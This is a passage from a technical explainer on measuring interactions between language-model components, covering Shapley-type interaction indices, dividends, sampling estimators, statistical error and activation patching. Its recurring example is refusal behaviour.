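$$\Delta_{AB}(T) = v(T \cup AB) - v(T \cup A) - v(T \cup B) + v(T)$$

For a larger set $S$, the corresponding quantity $\Delta_S(T)$ is the alternating sum of $v(T \cup L)$ over the subsets $L$ of $S$. It equals the sum of the dividends of $S \cup R$ over all subsets $R$ of $T$, so the interaction between A and B includes more dividends when more components are switched on.

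An interaction index combines all these values into one number. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, built such indices from linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition, which here requires that a dummy component not interact with the others. These conditions make the index a weighted sum of the $\Delta_S(T)$, where the weight of a context depends only on how many components it contains, but they don't determine the weights.

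Efficiency doesn't determine the weights either. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the four conditions that uniquely determine the Shapley value for individual components allow many indices for pairs. Each of the three best-known indices comes from adding a different requirement. In the formulas below, $s$ and $t$ are the sizes of $S$ and $T$.

**The Shapley interaction index** extends the random order. Fuse the members of $S$ into one artificial player, restore the players in random order, and measure $\Delta_S$ with the components that came back before the fused player. The average is

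$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{t!\,(n-t-s)!}{(n-s+1)!}\, \Delta_S(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{t-s+1}$$

The second form follows from the same argument as for the Shapley value. The dividend of a larger set $T$ counts only if its $t-s$ other members are all restored before the fused player, which happens in one out of every $t-s+1$ orders.

Roubens and Grabisch obtained this index by adding a recursive condition. For a pair of components A and B, it requires the interaction to equal A's Shapley value when B always works minus A's Shapley value when B is always ablated. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, thought this condition "rather technical" and derived the same index from a more intuitive condition. It requires that if some components have no effect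 until all of them are present, their interaction equals the value of a single player that stands in for the group.

The index does not satisfy efficiency, because its scores generally don't add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The scores of single components are their Shapley values, which already add up to that total, so the scores of all larger sets would have to sum to zero. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give an example with three players that each add 1 to the score and together add a further bonus $c$. Each pair receives $c/2$, so the pairs receive $3c/2$ in total for a bonus of $c$. Subtracting half of each pair score from the Shapley value of each of its two members makes the single and pair scores add up to $3 + c$, but leaves each player with $1 - c/6$. (The paper prints $1 - c/3$, but then the scores don't add up to $3 + c$.)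 If $c$ is greater than 6, the players have negative scores even though each helps on its own.

**The Shapley-Taylor index** keeps efficiency. The experimenter first chooses an order $k$, the size of the largest sets to score. A set with fewer than $k$ members receives its own dividend and nothing else. For a set with exactly $k$ members, restore all the components in random order and measure $\Delta_S$ with those that came back before every member of $S$:

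$$I_{\text{ST}}(S) = \frac{k}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{t}^{-1} \Delta_S(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \binom{t}{k}^{-1} m(T), \qquad |S| = k$$

The dividend of a set larger than $k$ is thus shared equally among its subsets of size $k$. In the example with the bonus, each player receives 1 and each pair receives $c/3$.

Dhamdhere and colleagues get this result by adding the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, if a score depends only on whether all members of $T$ are present, sets smaller than $T$ and below order $k$ receive none of it. Tsai and colleagues object that the scores of single components then depend only on their effects in the empty model. In the order-2 index, A's score is $v(A) - v(\varnothing)$, regardless of how A behaves when other components are working.

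**Faith-Shap** takes a different property of the Shapley value as its starting point. If one tries to predict every $v(S)$ by adding up one number per component, the Shapley values are the best numbers under a particular weighting of the errors. Tsai and colleagues extend the prediction to sets of up to $k$ components. They minimise

$$\sum_{\varnothing \subsetneq S \subsetneq N} \mu(S) \Big( v(S) - \sum_{L \subseteq S,\ |L| \le k} I_{\text{FS}}(L) \Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

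while requiring the prediction to be exact for the empty set and for $N$. They prove that, among indices defined by a weighted fit of this kind, only this one satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy condition and efficiency together. For sets of the largest size, the solution is again an average over contexts:

$$I_{\text{FS}}(S) = \frac{(2k-1)!}{((k-1)!)^2} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{(k+t-1)!\,(n-t-1)!}{(n+k-1)!}\, \Delta_S(T), \qquad |S| = k$$

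At order $n$, nothing is left to approximate, and both Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor return the dividends themselves. At order 2, which is the usual choice when researchers want pair scores, the indices treat the dividend of a larger set $T$, with $t \ge 3$ members, as follows:

| | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, symmetry and dummy | kept | kept | kept |
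| Efficiency | given up | kept | kept |
| Extra requirement | recursive condition | interaction distribution | best weighted fit |
| Multiple of $m(T)$ given to each pair in $T$ | $\frac{1}{t-1}$ | $\frac{2}{t(t-1)}$ | $\frac{6}{t(t+1)}$ |
| Multiple of $m(T)$ given to each single component in $T$ | $\frac{1}{t}$ | 0 | $-\frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}$ |

The last two rows show the drawbacks of making each index efficient. Suppose that refusal requires ten components and disappears if any of them is missing, so the only nonzero dividend is 1. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the 45 pairs 1/9, for a total of 5. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/45, for a total of 1. Faith-Shap's scores also add up to 1, with totals of about 2.45 for the pairs and −1.45 for the single components. The negative scores are coefficients of a curve that has to stay near zero until the last component is restored,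 so they do not show that any component opposes refusal.

### The three models, scored

With three components, A and B have only two contexts: C is either ablated or working. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap weight the contexts equally. Shapley-Taylor gives two thirds of the weight to the context with C ablated. (With four or more components, the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap also differ from each other.)

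| | Any one is enough | Any two are enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_{AB}$ with C ablated | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\Delta_{AB}$ with C working | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Pair score** | | | |
| Shapley interaction | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Score of each single component** | | | |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
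| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

All three indices give a pair of components a negative score when the components are redundant and a positive score when the model needs every component. In the middle column, where any two components are enough, A and B plainly interact, but two of the indices give them a score of zero.

The Shapley interaction index of A and B is zero because their interaction is +1 with C ablated and −1 with C working, and the index weights the two cases equally. The recursive condition also gives zero, because A's Shapley value is 1/2 whether B always works or is always ablated. When B always works, either A or C can do the remaining job. When B is always ablated, the model needs both A and C.

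Dhamdhere and colleagues call the zero "unexpected" and use it to argue for their own index. (They describe the model as a majority vote, which is equivalent for three players.) They also note that the Shapley interaction index gives the three players together a score of −2. For larger majority votes, the total over all sets grows in magnitude and alternates in sign, even though the score being explained never exceeds 1.

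Their criticism of the totals is sound, but the Shapley-Taylor score of 1/3 describes the pair no better. It is positive only because the index puts more weight on the context with C ablated. The index also gives the "any two" model the same scores as the model that needs all three components, 1/3 for each pair and 0 for each single component, although the two models behave very differently when one component fails. Faith-Shap separates these two models, but it gives the "any two" model the same scores as a purely additive one, in which each component contributes 1/3 whatever the others do. An order-2 index will always give some different models the same scores, because it compresses the seven dividends of three components (excluding $m(\varnothing)$) into six scores.

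Fujimoto and colleagues therefore warn against reading a zero as an absence of interaction. A zero means the members of the set have no simultaneous interaction on average, but the effects in individual contexts can still be large.

### Rare contexts can decide the sign

Cancellation doesn't require a perfectly balanced model. Tsai and colleagues give the example of 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but every pair causes a loss of 0.1 through friction, so a group of two or more has the value

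$$v(S) = |S| - 0.1 \binom{|S|}{2}$$

while one person alone achieves nothing. Once two other people are at work, any further pair has an interaction of exactly −0.1. Yet the Shapley interaction index for a pair is 0, and the Shapley-Taylor index is +0.1, which suggests that people help each other. Only Faith-Shap, at −0.091, comes close to the friction.

The difference comes from two unusual contexts. A pair's interaction is 1.9 when nobody else is working, because neither member can do anything alone, and −1.1 when one other person is working. The other eight context sizes each give −0.1. The Shapley interaction index weights all ten sizes equally, so it comes to zero (1.9 − 1.1 − 8 × 0.1 = 0). The context with nobody else working gets 18 percent of the weight in Shapley-Taylor, 10 percent in the Shapley interaction index and less than 5 percent in Faith-Shap.

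The same thing could easily happen in a language model, whose refusal scores mean little once it has lost nearly all its heads. Shapley-Taylor depends most on those scores. Faith-Shap gives them less weight for pairs, at least when there are many components, but it can still average over many coalitions in which half the model is missing. An experimenter can reduce the problem by choosing a small set $N$ and leaving the rest of the model intact, but then learns nothing about interactions with components outside $N$.

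### Expanding from the empty or the intact model

Dividends build the score up from the empty model, whereas most ablation experiments take the intact model and remove parts. The damage function $d(S)$ has dividends too:

$$m_d(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, d(T)$$

For a pair, this is $I_d$, the joint damage minus the two single damages. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, call the damage function the dual of $v$. When $v(\varnothing)$ is zero, either function determines the other, so an experimenter who measures every coalition can use either without losing information. But a structure that takes one term in one expansion may take a huge number of terms in the other.

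Pure redundancy is the extreme case. Suppose that any one of $n$ components is enough for refusal. Let $x_i$ be 1 if component $i$ is working and 0 if it is ablated. The model fails to refuse only if every $x_i$ is 0, so

$$v = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - x_i)$$

Multiplying out the product gives one term for every non-empty set of components, with a coefficient of +1 if the set has an odd number of members and −1 if it has an even number. These coefficients are the dividends, so all $2^n - 1$ of them have the same magnitude as the intact model's refusal score, which is 1. With ten components there are 1,023 dividends, and none is small enough to drop. Keeping only the terms for single components and pairs would predict a score of $10 - 45 = -35$ for the intact model, and adding the triples would give 85.

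Expanding the same structure from the intact model gives a single term. Removing nine or fewer of the ten components causes no damage, and removing all ten causes damage of 1, so the only nonzero dividend of $d$ is $m_d(N) = 1$. By contrast, a model that needs every component has one nonzero dividend when expanded from the empty model and $2^n - 1$ when expanded from the intact one, because removing any component destroys the refusal.

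In the model where any two of three components are enough, the dividends are the same whether we add components to the empty set or remove them from the full set. Removing one component causes no damage and removing two or three causes a damage of 1, so $d$ and $v$ are the same function. Each pair has a dividend of +1 in both expansions. In $v$ this means the pair is synergistic when the third component is absent, and in $d$ it means the pair is redundant when the third is present, which is the sign change described in the previous section.

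Claims that neural networks are simple because they have few large dividends depend on the choice of expansion. Ren and colleagues report that 10 to 100 dividends were usually enough to approximate the output of the networks they tested. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that dividends will be sparse under certain conditions, including that sets above some size have no dividend. That condition may be reasonable when the players are inputs, as they are in that paper, but it fails for a refusal mechanism with many interchangeable backups, even though a person could describe that mechanism in one sentence. Li and Zhang avoid this problem by extracting OR relationships separately, which shortens the description without adding anything that dividends couldn't express.

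A short description can still be hard to find. If ten components are redundant, the single term that describes their interaction appears only when the experimenter removes all ten at once. Removing each component alone, then every pair, then every triple would give 175 measurements of zero damage.

### Which context a pair score refers to

The different pair scores fit into one formula. Suppose that each component other than A and B works with probability $x$, independently of the rest. A larger set $T$ then contributes its dividend to the interaction only if its other $t - 2$ members are all working, so the expected interaction is

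$$D_{AB}(x) = \sum_{T \supseteq AB} m(T)\, x^{t-2}$$

At $x = 0$, all the other components are ablated and this is the dividend $m(AB)$. At $x = 1$, all the others are working and it equals $-I_d$, the pairwise damage interaction with its sign reversed. Fujimoto and colleagues call these the internal and external interaction indices.

The averages differ in the distribution of $x$. The Shapley interaction index weights all values from 0 to 1 equally. Order-2 Shapley-Taylor uses the density $2(1-x)$, which gives more weight to contexts with few working components, and order-2 Faith-Shap uses $6x(1-x)$, which gives more weight to contexts with about half of them working. The Banzhaf interaction index sets $x$ to 1/2, so every coalition of the other components counts equally.

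For the three models, $D_{AB}(x)$ is $x - 1$ if any one component is enough, $1 - 2x$ if any two are enough and $x$ if all three are needed. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, $1 - 2x$ falls from +1 to −1 and changes sign at one half, so no single number can summarise it. A paper that reports a pair as synergistic or redundant leaves out part of the result unless it also reports the state of the other components.

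The right context depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether refusal would persist without two particular heads needs their interaction at $x = 1$, with everything else working. The averaged indices give this context little weight when there are many components. If the players were all 234 heads and MLP blocks of Gemma 2 2B, its weight would be 1 in 233 in the Shapley interaction index, about 1 in 9,200 in Faith-Shap and about 1 in 27,000 in Shapley-Taylor. The developer can measure the interaction at $x = 1$ directly by scoring the intact model, the model without each head and the model without both. An average better describes how a pair behaves across many possible combinations of failures, but computing it exactly requires far more coalitions than anyone can run, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample.

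## Estimating interactions from a limited number of runs

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Those heads form 523,776 pairs and $2^{1024}$ coalitions. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, needed about 1.7 seconds to ablate a set of its heads and score it on 120 multiple-choice questions, using one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. At that speed, removing heads in every combination would take:

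| Heads removed | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| one at a time | 1,024 | 29 minutes |
| every pair | 523,776 | 10 days |
| every triple | 178,433,024 | 9.6 years |
| every possible set | about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ | about $10^{301}$ years |

The log-odds of refusal should cost roughly the same to measure, and a refusal rate more.

Measuring the interaction of every pair in the otherwise intact model is therefore slow but feasible. Exhaustive measurement becomes impractical for larger sets and for indices that average over contexts. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, which rules out exact methods for current models. To find only what backs up a particular head, an experimenter can ablate it and then test each remaining head in turn (conditional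 co-ablation), which takes about 1,000 runs. A fuller picture requires leaving most coalitions unmeasured and making assumptions about them.

### Grouping heads into a few players

Merging heads reduces the number of players in the game. To study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, Vaidvanathan and colleagues merged its 144 heads into two players: the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as responsible for the task, and the other 118. Ablating the 26 lowered the model's margin for the right name by 4.75 and ablating the 118 lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads therefore raise the margin when the 26 are intact but lower it when the 26 are ablated. Three ablations were enough to show this, though not which of the 118 heads are responsible.

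Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, grouped attention heads according to a division already present in the architecture. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each available position, then copies a mixture of the values at those positions, weighted by the comparisons. In many recent models, several heads in a layer share the same keys and values. Qu and colleagues treated each such set of heads as one player, which gave eight players per layer. With only 256 possible coalitions of eight players, the researchers could score every one and compute all the Harsanyi dividends. They did this separately for each layer, in models with up to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families.

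Their value function was the log-odds of the right answer, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. They ablated a head by making it attend equally to every position. The head still writes an average of the value vectors to the residual stream, so the experiment measures the effect of removing the head's selective attention.

In each layer, a few coalitions had large positive dividends, most had dividends near zero, and some had negative dividends. Qu and colleagues interpret the negative dividends as competition between heads, but redundancy and corrections for smaller subsets also produce them, as in the earlier three-component models.

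They used the dividends to choose which attention heads to protect. They left the heads in the coalition with the largest dividend unchanged and evened out overly concentrated attention in the rest. This raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on eight classification datasets from 66.5 to 77.0 percent. Adjusting every head made the model worse than adjusting none, so it helps to protect some heads. They report no comparison with protecting a random group of the same size, which would test whether the heads chosen using the dividends were the right ones.

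They also report that the sum of all dividends in the first layer rose from −3.93 to 371.50, and take this as a sign of more synergy. But excluding the empty set's dividend, that sum is the intact score minus the score with every player ablated, so it would rise even in a purely additive layer if the heads became more useful. A difference of 371.50 in log-odds is implausible, so the published totals are probably on some other scale.

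The study tested classification and question answering, not refusal. Each game covered one layer, so the study did not measure interactions across layers. Merging heads also hides interactions between individual heads. The dividend of two merged players is the sum of the dividends of every set of heads that includes at least one head from each player and no others. In Llama-3.1-8B, where each player has four heads, that sum has $15 \times 15 = 225$ terms, and large positive and negative terms can cancel. Interactions among a player's four heads are included in that player's own score, so a player whose heads back one another up looks the same as a player with a single indispensable head.

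Instead of merging, one can pick a few heads and leave the others running. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose ten heads of GPT-2 small with known roles in the name task and scored all 1,024 coalitions. Three of the ten had almost no effect, or a slightly harmful one, when tested alone, but had strong synergy with others in some contexts.

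Zooming in on one head gives an even smaller game. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, made the query, key and value of a head its three players. Each takes its activation from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, which gives eight coalitions, and the score is how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. The query's Shapley value is then exact:

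$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{3}[v(Q) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[v(QK) - v(K)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[v(QV) - v(V)] + \tfrac{1}{3}[v(QKV) - v(KV)]$$

In the name task, the heads that copy the name depended mostly on their queries, and the heads that steer those heads away from the wrong name depended mostly on their keys. Saurez and colleagues use only the Shapley values, but the same eight scores would also give every interaction between queries, keys and values.

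### Stopping at pairs

Another approach keeps all the heads as players and assumes that sets of three or more add nothing:

$$v(S) \approx b + \sum_{A \in S} w_A + \sum_{\{A,B\} \subseteq S} w_{AB}$$

For 1,024 heads, a model with only individual and pairwise effects still has 524,801 coefficients, so a researcher needs at least that many runs or a further restriction on the model. A factorization machine restricts the pairwise coefficients by giving each component a short vector and computing each pair's coefficient from its two vectors. Researchers have tried this method on refusal features.

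Aghilar and colleagues use a three-way XOR to illustrate what a model limited to pairs can miss. Three inputs are independent coin flips, and the target is 1 when the number of ones is odd. Any two inputs predict the target no better than chance, but all three determine it. The dividend of every single input and every pair is therefore zero when inputs are added starting from the empty set. An experimenter who starts with all three inputs notices the dependence immediately, because removing any one reduces the prediction to chance. The ten interchangeable backups described earlier are the opposite case, because they are easy to detect only when starting from the empty set.

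The assumption can at least be tested on held-out combinations of removals, as in the DNABERT-2 experiment described earlier. Any variance the pairwise model doesn't explain could come from noise or from interactions among three or more components.

### Sampling coalitions

Shapley values are averages, so researchers can estimate them from random samples. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) did this in *Neuron Shapley* for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.) They removed filters one at a time in random order, recorded each change in accuracy, and averaged each filter's changes over many orders. Two shortcuts each cut the work roughly tenfold. They abandoned an order once accuracy was so low that further removals could barely change it, and they stopped sampling a filter once they could tell with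 confidence whether it belonged in the top 100.

The first shortcut works better for measuring accuracy than for measuring refusal. A classifier's accuracy stays close to zero once most of its filters are removed, but the log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" can keep changing after a chat model has stopped producing sensible text.

Ghorbani and Zou scored single filters. Sampling can also estimate pairs, most simply for the Banzhaf interaction index. If each head works with probability one half,

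$$I_B(A,B) = 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_{AB}(S)\,v(S)\big]$$

where $\chi_{AB}(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains both heads or neither, and −1 if it contains exactly one. Every run contributes to the estimate for every pair, so 5,000 runs give a value for all 523,776 of them. After subtracting the average score, the standard error is about $4\sigma/\sqrt{5000}$, or $0.057\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score across random coalitions. That is a good price, but it buys an interaction in a model that is missing half its heads.

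The Shapley interaction index gives more weight to nearly intact models, which makes it harder to sample. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) analyse an estimator that reuses every run and draws all coalition sizes equally often. They prove that its variance grows at most with $\log n$ for single components, but with $n$ for pairs and $n^2$ for triples, where $n$ is the number of components. With 1,024 heads, $n$ is about 150 times $\log n$. The variance grows faster for interactions because some coalitions have a large weight but are almost never drawn. For heads A and B, the context in which all 1,022 other heads are working has a weight of 1/1,023 in the index, but the sampler draws the coalition that lacks only A and B about once in 537 million runs.

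### Searching for a few large interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume instead that only a few interactions are large and that each involves few components. They don't specify in advance which ones. Their method replaces dividends with a different expansion, the Fourier transform over parities:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

The term for $T$ changes sign whenever one member of $T$ is ablated or restored. For a pair, $F$ is a quarter of the Banzhaf interaction index.

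Kang and colleagues chose this expansion because dividends amplify noise. The dividend of all eight players in one of Qu and colleagues' layers adds and subtracts 256 scores. If those scores have independent errors of equal size, the dividend's error is 16 times as large as a single score's. Each Fourier coefficient is an average of the same scores, so its error is smaller than a single score's.

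SPEX finds the large coefficients without checking every set. It uses ablation patterns that combine the coefficients into a few hundred sums. If only a few coefficients are large, many sums will contain just one of them. The experimenter then repeats the measurements with certain components switched between working and ablated. A sum changes sign if its large coefficient belongs to a set with an odd number of the switched components, and after enough repeats the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code makes it possible to identify the set even when some signs are wrong.

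This method handles about 1,000 players, but needs around 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five among 100 players. Kang and colleagues tested it on pieces of a model's input, such as words, sentences and image patches. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it also assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a large set has an important interaction, so do its subsets. It fits decision trees to the results of random ablations and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. On film reviews and captioned images, more than 80 percent of the immediate subsets of important interactions were important too. The trees did poorly in simulations where sets of five were important but none of their subsets were.

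Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads. They took three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a time (96 heads) and measured the accuracy of 5,000 random selections of heads on 120 questions about American history. This took about two and a half hours per group of layers. They used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep, then tested the pruned models on the dataset's other 111 questions. These models were more accurate than those chosen with an additive fit or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections.

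Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that heads in the first three layers contributed largely independently. Interactions were much stronger in the later layers, mostly between heads in the same layer. Some of this pattern may come from the ablation method. After setting heads to zero, the researchers scaled up the rest of that layer's attention output to compensate, so removing one head strengthened every remaining head in its layer and none in other layers. With 16 of 32 heads left, removing another raises the multiplier from 2 to 2.13. But the same scaling was used in the early layers, so it doesn't by itself explain why interactions grew with depth.

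These results may not carry over to refusal, where redundancy may involve many heads. Suppose any one of ten heads is enough to produce a refusal. If each run leaves out a random half of the model's heads, all ten will be missing in one of every 1,024 runs, or about five times in 5,000. A fitted model that failed to account for those five runs would still predict nearly all the others correctly, and its high accuracy would hide that refusal depends on the group.

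A fitted model can also have interactions that the language model lacks. Thies and colleagues correct for this by using the sampled runs to estimate the trees' errors. Their method had lower error than ProxySPEX on 54 datasets, none of which concerned attention heads. With many players, the correction can add more noise than it removes, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n$ for pairs and $n^2$ for triples.

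### The standard error of one interaction

Even a directly measured pair has sampling error from the choice of prompts. Suppose that a model refuses 98 percent of harmful prompts with both heads working, 73 percent with either one alone and 12 percent with neither. These are the probabilities from the earlier example of two heads whose effects add on the log-odds scale. On refusal rates, the interaction is 0.98 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.12 = −0.36. If each rate comes from its own 200 independent prompts, the four variances add up:

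$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02 + 2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 + 0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.051$$

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to −0.26, so 200 prompts per condition are plenty to detect an effect this large. With the same number of prompts and similar refusal rates, an interaction of 0.05 would be no bigger than its standard error. It would take about 830 prompts per condition for that interaction to be twice its standard error.

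Most experimenters use the same prompts in all four conditions. They can then compute an interaction for each prompt and take the standard error from how much those values vary. For a simple comparison of two conditions, sharing prompts helps whenever their results are positively correlated. For an interaction, it can help or hurt. In the example, suppose that restoring a head never turns a refusal into compliance. The outcome depends on whether losing A and losing B affect the same prompts:

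| The model refuses this prompt | Interaction | Share if the same prompts are affected | Share if different prompts are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| even with neither head | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| with either head alone | −1 | 61% | 36% |
| with one particular head, but not the other alone | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| only with both heads | +1 | 25% | 0% |
| never | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| **Standard error, 200 shared prompts** | | **0.060** | **0.034** |

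Both columns give the same four refusal rates and the same interaction of −0.36. Aghilar and colleagues prove a general rule for a similar design, in which all four conditions share the same random replacement values. Sharing reduces the error if the sum of the four covariances between conditions that differ by one component is larger than the sum of the other two covariances (both with neither, and A alone with B alone).

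Using the same prompts in every run can greatly reduce the margin of error for an interaction measured on a continuous score. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompt pairs throughout. Their 95 percent margins for the damage from ablating all heads, the 26 and the 118 were 0.15, 0.14 and 0.08. Three independent samples with those margins would give a margin of 0.22 for the interaction, but the actual margin was 0.08.

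None of these formulas helps if the prompts aren't independent. Two hundred rewordings of twenty requests contain much less information than 200 separate requests.

### False finds among many pairs

Testing all 523,776 pairs at the 5 percent threshold should produce about 26,000 apparent interactions even if none exist. If every estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the largest false interaction would be around 0.25. The Bonferroni correction, which Aghilar and colleagues apply to their comparisons between methods, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With this many pairs, an estimate would have to be about 5.3 standard errors from zero to count as significant.

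An error in one head's single damage also affects the estimated interactions of all 1,023 pairs that include that head. If chance makes the single damage look too large, the head will appear to have an AND relationship with every other head, and a map of the results will show it as a hub.

Taking the strongest result over many contexts tends to overstate the interaction, just as searching many pairs does. Aghilar and colleagues define a pair's synergy as its largest positive interaction in any context, and its redundancy as the largest negative one. Among ten heads, each pair has 256 contexts. If the true interaction were zero in all of them and the errors were independent, the largest estimate would still average almost three standard errors above zero.

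The simplest remedy for estimates that are large by luck is to choose the pairs on one set of prompts and measure them again on another, where those estimates will shrink. Held-out coalitions test whether the fitted interactions predict new combinations, and a good study needs both checks. Repeating the experiment matters for small effects even when the pairs were not chosen by a search. Shreyas and colleagues declined to interpret the small interactions in five of their six medical models because they had not replicated them.

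Removing random sets of the same size shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. When Ghorbani and Zou removed their 20 top-ranked filters, accuracy fell from 74 to 8 percent, while removing 20 random filters changed nothing. The control can also overturn a finding, as it did in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which ranked the 324 heads of a model of gene activity by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Ablating 20 random heads significantly reduced the model's performance, and the paper concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

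A pair of components should be compared with random pairs from the same layers whose members do similar damage when ablated individually. Two heads that each cause a lot of damage when ablated can depart further from additivity than two that cause almost none, so comparing against arbitrary pairs would make the interaction between nearly any two important heads look unusually large.

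## What patching one component at a time measures

In most studies of how a model produces a behaviour, experimenters patch one component, record how far the output moves, restore the component and go on to the next. They then treat the components with the largest effects as the mechanism. These studies don't estimate interactions, but if components interact, each measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the model during the patch. Researchers can most easily judge how much this matters on a task whose mechanism they already know in detail. For realistic language models, the best-documented case is the name task from earlier experiments.

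### A circuit for choosing the right name

The task's full name is indirect object identification. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after words like "John gave a drink to", so the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this with its 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference over all the sentences was 3.56.

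Their circuit contains 26 heads with different roles:

- Duplicate token heads, induction heads and previous token heads together detect that "John" has already appeared, and where.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads do the opposite and lower the logit of the name they attend to.
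- Eight backup name mover heads mostly matter once the name movers are gone.

Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, so the average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name to avoid.

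The name movers write the answer, but removing all three at once lowered the margin by only 5 percent. Wang and colleagues found the backups by repeating their search with the name movers removed. Similarly, the model still did the task well after they removed any one MLP except the first, but it failed after they removed all the MLPs above the first.

### What noising and denoising each miss

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the result that surprised Wang and colleagues. Suppose components A and B both feed a third component, C, and only C writes refusal to the output. Each component has a clean activation from a harmful prompt and a corrupted one from a harmless prompt.

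| Run | C needs both A and B | C needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | refuses | refuses |
| Clean run, A corrupted (noising) | complies | refuses |
| Corrupted run | complies | complies |
| Corrupted run, A clean (denoising) | complies | refuses |

Noising compares the top two rows. It detects A if C needs both inputs, but not if either is enough, because B is still clean and maintains the refusal. Denoising compares the bottom two rows and detects A in the opposite case. Restoring A brings the refusal back if either input is enough, but has no effect if C needs both, because B is still corrupted. The same holds for B. Heimersheim and Nanda give a later head that depends on an earlier one as a real example of AND, and backup heads as an example of OR.

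If clean components count as working and corrupted ones as ablated, noising A measures $v(AB) - v(B)$ and denoising A measures $v(A) - v(\varnothing)$. These are A's contributions when every other component works and when none does. Running both tests can still miss a component's contribution. In the model where any two of three components are enough, neither test shows any effect, because noising one component leaves two working and denoising one restores only that one.

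Denoising results also depend on a component's depth. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies both word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. So when patching in activations from a harmful prompt triggers a refusal, those activations may already contain the results of earlier components' processing of that prompt.

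### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, base a search procedure on this difference. They patch connections from sender components to receiver components, and call a receiver and its senders a gate. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every sender is present. In an OR gate, one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately. Noising therefore finds all the connections in AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds all those in OR and ADDER gates.

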